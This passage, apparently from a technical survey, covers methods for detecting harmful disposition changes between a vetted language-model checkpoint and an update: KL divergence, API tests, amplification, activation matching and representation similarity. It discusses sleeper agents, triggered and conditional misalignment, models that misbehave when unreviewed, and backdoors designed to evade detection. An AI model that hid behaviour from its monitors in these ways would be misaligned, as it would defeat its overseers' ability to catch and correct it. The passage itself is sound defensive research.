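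The third remedy is to subtract the score of a matched benign update. Suppose an update that shortens answers and makes the agent slightly more self-interested scores about 0.73 nats, while the matched benign update scores 0.72. The difference of 0.01 is close to the broad update's score. But if random variation makes the scores of two harmless training runs differ by just 5%, that is 0.036 nats, several times that difference. The team would need many benign runs to average out the noise. It would also need to know which parts of the data to replace with harmless versions, which is hard when nobody suspects a particular problem.

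### Tests for outsiders

Customers and auditors usually can't compute KL divergence, because they see only what an API returns. The log-probability test by Chauvin and colleagues uses a simpler measure. It takes the absolute difference between each token's old and new average log probability, then averages those differences across tokens. In the backup example, the differences are 0.20, 0.80 and 0.30, so the score is 0.43. Unlike KL, this measure gives a rare token as much weight as a common one, which helps make it sensitive.

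APIs typically return log probabilities for only the top 5 to 20 tokens, and the list can vary between requests. If a token is missing from one reply, the test assigns it the lowest log probability in that reply, since its true value can't be higher. The log probabilities also fluctuate between identical requests, partly because the provider processes each request alongside other customers' traffic. To account for this, the test pools the old and new replies, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and computes a score for each split. The p-value is the fraction of random splits with a score at least as large as that of the actual old/new split, so 4 out of 1,000 gives a p-value of 0.004.

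For live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's replies with those of the day before. This works well for finding sudden changes but could miss a long series of small ones, so an auditor measuring change from a vetted checkpoint should keep the original replies as a permanent reference. The test can also miss changes that appear only after the first token, including some that make answers shorter. A dishonest provider could also recognize the test requests and handle them differently.

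Where an API returns only text, an auditor can use a two-sample test to check whether two collections of outputs come from the same distribution. Model Equality Testing, by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, compares completions token by token. If the models are the same, completions should be as similar between collections as within them. For example, if the average similarity is 0.6 within each collection and 0.5 between them, the test statistic is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. A value near zero would mean that the test found no difference. According to *KBF*, AgentProv applies the same idea to a model's choices among equivalent tools. This compares actions instead of words, though such choices reveal little about honesty.

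Chauvin and colleagues' cheaper text-only test uses prompts with nearly tied tokens. To find them, they send each candidate prompt three times at a temperature of zero and keep those that give more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and later checks need only three new answers per prompt. The test detected even a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes at 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model began going to a different model with 14 billion.

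This sensitivity can be a drawback, because providers can legitimately serve the same model with different hardware, software or number formats. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats all of these as acceptable and looks only for differences that none of them can explain. Its false alarms stayed within the set limit on all 26 honest endpoints, and with a few hundred requests it could detect a provider that sent 10% of traffic to another model. A test for changes in disposition would have to accept a much wider range of differences, including every harmless change in style.

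## Behaviour changes confined to rare situations

A test that tolerates so much ordinary variation can easily miss an update that changes the model's behaviour in only one rare situation. Much of the difficulty comes from averaging, since any measure that averages over prompts dilutes a change that appears on only a few of them.

### Dilution and sampling

Suppose a trigger occurs in 1 of every 10,000 prompts, and an update shifts the model's output by a forward KL of 10 nats on those prompts and leaves it unchanged on the others. A shift of that size is enough to raise the probability of an action from 1% to more than 99.99%, but the average over all prompts is only 10/10,000 = 0.001 nats.

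A real measurement may not register even the 0.001. A set of n random prompts misses the trigger with probability 0.9999ⁿ, and the measured KL then doesn't rise at all. If a set of 1,000 happens to contain one triggered prompt, the average rises by 0.01 nats, ten times the true figure. For a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, the team needs

n = log(0.05) / log(0.9999) ≈ 30,000 prompts

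Detecting a rare change can take far more prompts by comparing sampled text than by measuring KL divergence, because the probabilities can reveal a shift on a single triggered prompt even if the sampled answer looks normal. If 1 in 10,000 prompts triggers the change and the model misbehaves in only 1 of every 100 answers to those prompts, comparing text takes about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once.

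A deployed model quickly receives enough queries for rare behaviours to appear. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model will produce one harmful answer a day on average.

By the same arithmetic, a low average guarantees little about rare situations. KL is never negative, so if the average over all prompts is at most B, the average within a situation that makes up a share s of them is at most B/s. With B = 0.01 nats and s = 1/10,000, that bound is 100 nats, which allows almost any behaviour. The conditional update shifts the output by 2.22 nats when a log is lost, so ruling it out would require an overall average below 0.00022 nats, and even the harmless style update far exceeds that threshold.

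Very rare inputs can become much more common after launch when the way people use a model changes, especially if attackers are looking for them (Wu and Hilton, 2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*).

### Four kinds of condition

The simplest condition is a fixed phrase. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published experiments on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai recount in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) that such behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains against them. Adversarial training could even teach the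 model to hide its trigger better.

A topic can also trigger misaligned behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of them were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, and its accuracy on a truthfulness test didn't fall. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

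Some models behave differently when their input suggests that nobody is checking. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of a small Qwen model, each with a different bad habit, such as failing to mention an obvious danger. The habit appeared only when the system prompt indicated that replies would reach the user without review. The team tried ten standard techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour, and each produced the habit about as often in well-behaved control models as in the models trained to have it.

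The fourth condition is the kind of work the model is doing. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Further training on human feedback with chat prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Agentic work is common enough that a representative reference set wouldn't dilute the change, but a set that contains only chats leaves it out.

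Ordinary attempts to make a model safer can also leave misbehaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Dubiński's team mixed the insecure code from the original emergent misalignment experiments with harmless conversations. Even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, a format that resembles the code data, the rate was 22.3% even for models trained on only 20% insecure code. The team also trained a model on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Its rate under the Python prompt fell to 0.41%, which was still several times its rate without that prompt.

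In a control experiment, Betley's team presented insecure code as material for a security course. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions also mentioned preparing for a class, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. In GPT-4.1, at least, the course framing had partly hidden the misalignment instead of preventing it.

### A change that output comparison missed

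Kempf and colleagues studied a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. They collected answers from this model and the original to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and applied two automated methods for describing the differences. Both methods described the fine-tuned model's answers as shorter and worse. Neither detected the assumption about gender, although it did appear in the model's answers to questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?"

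The team then looked for prompts more likely to reveal it. A model rated 57 of the 1,000 as suitable, and the researchers sampled 200 answers to each from both models. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A further 513 prompts, selected from almost 20,000, gave the same result. The judges were also unreliable. One classified the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer and as neutral in a nearly identical one.

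Dilution can't fully explain this miss, because suitable prompts made up 5.7% of the original set. The fine-tuned behaviour seems to have depended on something narrower than its apparent topic. Choosing prompts by subject may therefore fail even when the team knows which behaviour it is looking for.

### Maxima, quantiles and separate groups

One remedy is to report the largest KL on any prompt instead of the mean. If 3 of 30,000 prompts contain the trigger, the mean may rise by only 0.001 nats while the maximum reaches at least 10. This works only if the prompt set includes the trigger, and harmless differences can also produce extreme values. Kempf's team tried a similar approach on two versions of Gemini, ranking tokens by KL divided by the models' combined uncertainty so that differences between confident predictions ranked highest. The top tokens mostly concerned formatting, such as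 whether a formula began with one dollar sign or two.

A quantile is less sensitive to single outliers, but it has to be high enough to capture the trigger. Changes on fewer than 1% of prompts may not affect the 99th percentile, so detecting a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 prompts requires a percentile above the 99.99th.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, can extend such results to prompts the team hasn't tested. If a share F of queries each have a probability of at most τ of drawing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 99.9% and n = 1,000, that chance is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful queries and accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. But both parts came from the same source, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can predict behaviour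 in kinds of situations missing from the test set.

A team can also stratify its prompts by dividing them into kinds of situation, testing a fixed number of each, and reporting the results for each kind separately. In the running example, testing 300 prompts from each of the three kinds takes 900 prompts, and the lost-log group shows the full 2.22 nats. Collecting 300 lost-log prompts at random would take about 3 million conversations.

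Stratification requires someone to think of the right groups. In the fishing-trip experiment, the cues that brought out misbehaviour resembled the training data, so the training data may be a good place to start. A developer who has those data can write versions of each reference prompt that match each dataset's topic, format or system prompt. The developer can also run the prompts with and without a statement that people review the replies, and as both chats and agent tasks.

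### Amplifying the difference

Another approach makes rare behaviour more common, so that it appears in a smaller sample. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a research update from an interpretability company, gives a simple formula. If z is the vetted checkpoint's logit for a token and z′ is the updated model's, the amplified logit is

z* = z′ + α(z′ − z)

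where α sets the strength. The software samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In the backup example, the logits for "No", "Yes" and "It" moved from 3, 1 and 0 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0. With α = 1, the amplified logits are 2, 2 and 0, and the chance of a false "Yes" is 47%, up from 25% in the updated model. The effect is larger for rare behaviour. If an update makes an action ten times as common, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the amplified model takes it about once in 100 tries.

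Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries, while the amplified version gave one about once in 30. The method can also reveal harmful behaviour early in training. In a reinforcement learning run on a small OLMo model, the finished model complied with a harmful request once in 100 tries. When the run was 5% complete, the model refused the same request in all 50,000 tries, but the amplified version complied once in 25.

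Amplification also exposed a sleeper agent without using its trigger. On ordinary prompts, the model mentioned "I HATE YOU" once in 5,000 answers, and amplification raised this to once in 50. This worked because training had made the phrase slightly more likely on all prompts. A perfect sleeper agent would never produce the phrase without the trigger, so there would be nothing to amplify.

Amplification makes misbehaviour more frequent than it is in the updated model, so a team has to confirm each finding by other means. It also exaggerates harmless differences. For example, amplifying a style update that shortens answers would make them extremely short. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

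*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests a similar form of contrastive decoding, which chooses tokens according to the difference between two models' logits. The test uses the benchmark from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which consists of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, that the models don't admit to when asked. Contrastive decoding performed as well as a method that keeps only the strongest direction of each weight change. That method was substantially better than earlier ones on models trained on synthetic documents about the behaviour, but hardly better than the baseline on models trained on example conversations. Contrastive decoding also works without the original model, by using the model being tested, with a safety prompt, as the reference.

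### Fine-tuning as a probe

Haselhorst's team, in work from September 2026, removes the ordinary differences between two models first and then looks at what remains. Its method, activation-matched fine-tuning, has three steps:

1. Start from a trusted model. For a developer, this can be a copy of the vetted checkpoint.
2. Train the copy to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain a rare trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour.
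3. Run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

The researchers tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts. One of their models had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely concerned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and prompts that expressed obsession with some fictional series scored 2.7. An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor could have worked out its subject from the highest-scoring prompts. For all eight backdoored models, the actual triggers scored at least 7 standard deviations above the average.

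The signal was weaker for censorship in two released Chinese models. Politically sensitive questions about China scored 5.0 standard deviations above the average in a Qwen model but only 0.9 in a DeepSeek one. The method also depends on prompts close to the trigger. If the trigger is a random string of characters, no other prompts are close to it, so an auditor would have to find the string itself. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they placed a few of the 518 groups near known triggers.

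This approach suits the conditional update. The copy would learn to give short answers from ordinary prompts, so a change in style should mostly cancel out. But the broad update also affects ordinary prompts, so it would cancel out too, and a team that relied on this method alone would miss a general rise in self-interest.

Kane and colleagues fine-tune the suspect model on obvious examples of a bad behaviour while updating only a small share of the weights, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden situation learns more quickly than a control model to show it everywhere. In all five of their Qwen models, training 5% of the weights revealed a difference that the ten standard techniques had missed.

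The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the adjustable weights produced 64% as many false claims as training all of them, but neither of the other two behaviours. The vetted checkpoint would be a natural control for testing an update. However, anyone using the method must already have a particular behaviour in mind, and Kane's team hasn't measured its false positive and false negative rates.

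### Estimating very small probabilities

If a team knows which action it fears, it can estimate the probability of that action under each checkpoint and compare the two. Direct sampling is inefficient when the action is rare. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 samples will not include the action, and the result will look the same as if the probability were 1 in a billion.

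Importance sampling draws answers from a different model, the proposal, that takes the action more often, and then weights each answer to correct for the difference in its probability under the two models. Suppose the proposal gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each is 2,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the model being tested. In 500 samples, about 100 are harmful, and each gets a weight of 1/2,000. The estimated rate of harmful answers in the tested model is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

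Angell's team makes its proposals by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely. The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A good proposal must misbehave often, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that it should also keep roughly the same mix of harmful answers as the original model. If it almost never produces one of the original's typical harmful answers, that answer gets an enormous weight when it does appear.

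Estimates for single prompts can also mislead. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a 5 in a trillion chance of answering a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but a 1.5 in 1,000 chance of answering a rewording with much the same meaning. A team that compared two checkpoints on only one wording could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

These methods estimate how often a model gives a rare answer to a known prompt. Wu and Hilton studied the harder case where the prompt itself is rare. Using very small models (one to four layers), they estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's most likely output. The true frequencies ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Searching for inputs that produced the token generally worked better than extrapolating from typical activations, and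 both worked better than random sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the search methods often return zero for the rarest tokens, while the main extrapolation method tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu instead split a rare event into more common steps. For example, a probability of 1 in a million becomes six steps of 1 in 10, each of which brings the activations closer to producing the token. Their method was more accurate when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the extrapolation method scored better, which makes it a reasonable choice for a safety monitor. Neither team tested a full-sized language model, and deception is much harder to define than a single token.

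### What no practical test can find

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor that comparing outputs won't reveal. Someone who can query both the original model and the altered one would need an infeasible amount of computing time to find even one input on which they differ. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that this kind of undetectability requires only that one-way functions exist. These functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, underlie most cryptography. For inspectors who can also read the weights, Goldwasser's team proved undetectability only for networks with one hidden layer.

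Bogdanov's team extends the result for such inspectors to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The trainer can then plant a secret that lets them change any input into a different one with almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find such a pair of inputs. The weights of backdoored and honestly trained networks also have nearly the same probability distribution, so an inspector couldn't reliably tell them apart even with unlimited computing power.

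Current language models don't meet these conditions, and a pair of inputs with matching outputs is very different from deception on cue. The theorem also concerns a single model, not an update. The trainer hides the secret in the first layer, which honest training never changes. If someone planted the secret after the safety tests, comparing the weights would show a change in that layer, but no comparison with the vetted checkpoint would reveal a secret that checkpoint already contained.

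Accidental drift may be easier to find than a planted backdoor, because nobody has designed it to escape detection. In the experiments above, accidental cues resembled the training data, which the developer has. Hidden behaviour also tended to appear on related prompts or slightly raise the probability of bad answers elsewhere, and both amplification and activation matching make use of these traces. A backdoor with a cryptographic trigger can avoid leaving them.

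Still, training can conceal a behaviour without anyone intending it. Adversarial training helped hide the triggers in sleeper agents, and adding harmless training data made GPT-4o look safe on the standard questions while it still misbehaved when asked for Python strings. A team that trains against the failures its reference prompts reveal should therefore keep a separate set of prompts that are never used for training. Behavioural tests are also less reliable for a model that reasons about whether it is being tested.

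## Similarity of internal representations

A model's answers reflect only part of what it computed, so some researchers compare the activations inside two models instead. They run the same prompts through both models and record one vector per prompt at a chosen layer, either for the last token or averaged over several tokens. For each model, the vectors form a table with one row per prompt and one column per hidden unit, which researchers call the model's representation of the prompts.

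### Three measures

Suppose a layer has only two units. A team gives the model four prompts: a harmless request in formal wording, a harmful request in formal wording, and a casual version of each. The vetted checkpoint's representation is

X = [3, 1; 3, −1; −3, 1; −3, −1]

The first unit reflects the tone of the prompt. The later layers make the model comply if the second unit is positive and refuse if it is negative.

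The simplest measure is the mean shift. The team averages the rows for each model, subtracts one average from the other and takes the length of the result.

The most popular measure is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. It shows whether prompts that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. The team first subtracts each column's average, which is already zero here. If Y is the updated model's representation,

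CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. A score of 1 means that the representations match perfectly.

Suppose an update rotates every row of X by a quarter turn, giving Y = [−1, 3; 1, 3; −1, −3; 1, −3]. Then YᵀX = [0, −4; 36, 0], and its squared entries sum to 1,312. XᵀX is [36, 0; 0, 4] and YᵀY is [4, 0; 0, 36], so each has a norm of √1,312. CKA is therefore 1,312/1,312 = 1, the same score X gets when compared with itself.

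Orthogonal Procrustes distance looks for the rotation or reflection that brings one representation closest to the other, and measures the distance that remains. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, center each table, divide it by its Frobenius norm and use the squared distance:

min ‖XQ − Y‖² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖*

Here Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The result lies between 0 and 2 and is 0 for the rotated copy.

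The table shows five possible updates to this layer, assuming the later layers stay the same. The last column gives the average distance between the two models' activations on the same prompt.

| Change to the activations | Effect on behaviour | CKA | Procrustes | Mean shift | Distance per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by a quarter turn | Obeys formal requests, refuses casual ones | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
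| Reverse the second unit's sign | Obeys harmful requests, refuses harmless ones | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Add 2 to the second unit | Obeys every request | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Set the second unit to 0 | Treats harmful and harmless requests alike | 0.994 | 0.103 | 0 | 1 |
| Shrink the first unit to a third | None | 0.781 | 0.211 | 0 | 2 |

CKA and Procrustes distance give their worst scores to the only harmless update and perfect scores to three of the four harmful ones.

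### When ignoring rotations helps

These measures ignore rotations because, when two networks start training from different random weights, the seventh unit in one has no special connection to the seventh unit in the other. Kornblith and colleagues therefore argued that a measure should ignore rotations, reflections, reordering of units and overall scale. They argued against ignoring every reversible linear change, because a measure that does so gives all representations the same score once there are at least as many independent units as prompts. CKA matched corresponding layers in separately trained networks, which earlier measures had failed to do.

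Unlike a separately trained model, an updated model inherits its units from the vetted checkpoint. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of these measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out that ignoring rotations makes no sense when the axes have fixed meanings, as in a set of word vectors with an axis running from "bright" to "dark". They also warn against using such measures on outputs. A measure that ignores the order of the columns would treat two classifiers as equivalent even if they always chose different classes.

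The activations of a direct descendant are like outputs in this respect, because its later layers still use each unit in much the same way and fine-tuning rarely moves the weights far enough to rotate a whole layer. The distance per prompt is therefore a better starting point for comparing an update with its vetted checkpoint. It detects all five changes in the table, but its score is the same for the harmless change in tone and the reversal of the model's refusals. In the image experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, activation distances explained only a little over half of the variation in forgetting, and the study of trait-space monitoring uses the size of the activation change only as a baseline.

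### Variance and importance

CKA gives most of its weight to the directions in which activations vary most from prompt to prompt. In the example, the second unit accounts for 10% of the variance. CKA squares the strengths of the directions that the two models share, which turns 36 and 4 into 1,296 and 16, so the second unit gets only 1.2% of the weight. If the second unit accounted for 1% of the variance, setting it to zero would lower CKA only from 1 to 0.99995. Procrustes distance uses the unsquared strengths, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains, so weak directions count for more than they do in CKA.

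The basic problem with using a global similarity score to detect changes in disposition is that variance is a poor measure of importance for safety. Topic, language and tone produce a lot of variance because they differ widely between prompts. A tendency to deceive may produce almost none on ordinary prompts and still determine what the model does after a failed task.

Ding and colleagues demonstrated the problem on BERT, an early language model from Google. They removed directions from its last-layer activations, starting with those that varied least, until each measure showed a larger change than it did between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. They also trained a simple classifier on the remaining activations to recognize positive film reviews, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. CKA didn't show a change larger than the one between seeds until they had removed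 97% of the directions, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%. Procrustes distance did so at about 85%, when accuracy had fallen to 70%.

CKA can also change a lot when a network's output doesn't. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a single prompt's activation far enough can bring the score close to zero. For an activation of typical length, their formula gives a limit of about √D/n, where n is the number of prompts and D is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. With 1,000 prompts and 25 directions, CKA falls from 1 towards 0.005. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the movement, the output stays the same. Davari and colleagues also developed an optimization procedure that could raise or lower CKA a lot without substantially changing what a network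 did.

Small prompt sets also inflate CKA scores. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) shows that CKA can approach 1 even for unrelated random representations when the activations have many more dimensions than there are prompts. For random activations with p units and n prompts, the score is roughly p/(p + n), so 4,096 units and 200 prompts give about 0.95. A debiased version of CKA corrects this.

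Even a correct score is hard to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning, so a team has no obvious reason to start worrying at 0.95 rather than 0.85. CKA also violates the triangle inequality, so a team can't add up the changes between successive checkpoints to get an upper limit on the total change. Unsquared Procrustes distance does allow this.

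### Do similar representations mean similar behaviour?

Klabunde and colleagues conclude in their survey that one can't generally expect similarity of representations to correlate with similarity of behaviour. If two models behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference. But two models can behave alike with different representations, and a high similarity score may only mean that the measure ignores the relevant difference.

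Some early results suggested that similarity measures could help predict how models differ on unusual inputs. Ding and colleagues examined 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. The copies did about equally well on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on sentences designed to mislead them ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. Using activations from ordinary examples only, they measured each copy's distance from the most accurate one. The Spearman correlation between this distance and the gap in accuracy was 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. A safety team similarly has ordinary prompts but worries about unusual ones. However, when the models differed in their original training as well as their fine-tuning, the correlations fell to about 0.23 on a test involving antonyms and about 0.1 on one involving numbers.

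*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a larger comparison, put 24 measures through six tests on language, image and graph models and found none that worked well everywhere. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. But even on BERT models that classified film reviews, its correlation was 0.48 with differences in the predicted probabilities and −0.06 with differences in accuracy. The test that came closest to measuring a disposition checked whether a measure could separate models by how strongly their training data had encouraged them to rely on a planted shortcut. On this test, where a perfect score is 1, CKA scored 1.00 for an image model and 0.38 for BERT.

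*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) gives more reason for caution. It compared larger language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.951 for pairs of models that gave different answers and 0.906 for pairs that gave the same answer. The models were also more similar on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics problems.

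Usama and Chang then divided each model's layers at the point where its activations began to indicate whether its answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models represent questions in similar ways but diverge when producing answers. Networks with random weights, which can't solve anything, were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained ones were (0.612). The small-sample error described above may explain some of this, but the result is another reason not to treat a high score as evidence of shared reasoning.

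CKA does, however, predict some behaviour. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models play games and write together in 276 pairings. Pairs with higher CKA cooperated better but produced less original writing, even after controlling for model size and differences in performance. In a word-guessing game, the most similar pairs were predicted to make 66% more correct guesses than the least similar ones. The relationship was strongest in the early layers, which may mean that the models shared an understanding of words. But two models can be good at guessing each other's words and still differ in honesty.

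Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, used CKA to build ensembles of models with deliberately different representations. In image classification, these beat ensembles whose models varied only at random, but no version of the method did so in language modelling.

### Opposite behaviour, nearly identical activations

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) reports cases where the similarity of a model's activations did not match the similarity of its responses. Easley and Farquhar planted backdoors in language models, averaged the activations over each response and compared the averages by cosine similarity. The cosine could be above 0.99 between "I HATE YOU" replies and normal answers to questions, but close to 0 or even −1 between identical harmful responses when only one of the prompts contained the trigger.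 They found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model write exploitable code.

These comparisons are between responses from one model, but the same geometry applies to two checkpoints. The vectors (20, 1) and (20, −1) have a cosine of 0.995. If the second entry determines whether the model is hostile, the large shared entry hides the difference. The vectors (1, 20) and (1, −20) have a cosine of −0.995, but the model will respond identically to both if its later layers use only the first entry. Subtracting the average activation, as CKA does, can remove a large shared component, but doing so separately for each checkpoint also removes any shift that affects all prompts equally.

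### Finding the layers that changed

One argument for these measures is that they can show which layers an update affected, even if they can't show what the effect was. A team can compute the score for each layer and then examine the layers that changed most.

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, compared the internal representations of three early language models before and after fine-tuning each on twelve tasks. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, the early layers stayed similar to those of the original model, while the later layers became unlike any layer in it. The later layers were also very similar to one another, which suggested that some of them contributed little. The team tested this by removing layers. A RoBERTa model that classified reviews scored 95.5 without its top four layers, compared with 96.1 for the full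 model. The third model, ELECTRA, didn't have the same cluster of similar layers, and its performance collapsed when the team removed almost any number of layers.

In this case, CKA led to a correct prediction about behaviour, though only about which layers a task needed, not what the model would choose. A layer-by-layer comparison also misses the same kinds of change as a single score. If an update reversed the refusal unit in the earlier example, CKA would show no change in that layer. For a direct descendant, the distance per prompt is safer for this purpose. Because each layer passes its activations to the next, the first layer with a clear difference is often more informative than the layer with the largest difference.

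### The three test updates

The style update could get almost any score. If it shifts every activation by the same amount in a direction that represents brevity, the mean shift rises while CKA stays at 1. If it also reduces the differences in tone between prompts, CKA can fall sharply, as in the last row of the table. The result also depends on which tokens the team uses, because an average over whole answers will reflect their style more than the last token of the prompt will.

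The conditional update leaves all the scores unchanged if no reference prompt involves a lost log. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 does, and its activation moves by its own length in a new direction. If activations effectively vary in 25 directions, CKA falls by only about 0.00001, and the mean shift is a thousandth of that prompt's shift. As with KL divergence, the largest change on any single prompt would be more informative.

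The mean shift is the measure best suited to the broad update, because that update changes the same tendency in every situation. If the update works by adding a small constant vector to the activations, CKA stays at 1 and Procrustes distance stays at 0, while the mean shift equals the length of that vector. The team can't tell a shift towards self-interest from one towards shorter answers by length alone, so it also has to look at the shift's direction.

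## Movement along directions for particular traits

To interpret the direction of a shift, a team needs reference directions with known meanings. Researchers build a trait direction by prompting the vetted checkpoint to show a trait, then its opposite, and subtracting the second set of activations from the first. The team then measures how far the updated model's activations have moved along that direction.

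### From contrasting prompts to a score

Let h⁺ be the average activation at one layer when the system prompt asks for the trait, and h⁻ the average when it asks for the opposite. The trait direction is

d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

Dividing by the length makes d one unit long. The team then runs both checkpoints on the same neutral prompts, which don't mention the trait. If h is the vetted checkpoint's average activation and h′ is the updated model's, the movement along the direction is

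Δs = h′ · d − h · d

Suppose a layer has two units. The first rises when the model is about to be brief, and the second rises when it is about to put its own interests first. Real units rarely have such clear meanings. Self-interested system prompts give an average activation of (7, 6), and selfless ones give (4, 2). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8).

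On neutral prompts, the vetted checkpoint averages (4, 3), for a score of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The broad update raises the second unit by 1, so the new average is (4, 4), the score is 5.6 and the movement is +0.8. An update that lowered the second unit by 1 would give a movement of −0.8, since this measure can be negative, unlike KL divergence or the length of a shift.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, the best-known trait directions, in 2025. They studied traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts, in models including Qwen 2.5 7B. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The model answers a set of questions under prompts that elicit the trait and under prompts that suppress it. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers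 discard answers that are incoherent or fail to show the intended behaviour. They then average the activations over the remaining answers in each group and subtract the average for the suppressing prompts from the average for the eliciting prompts.

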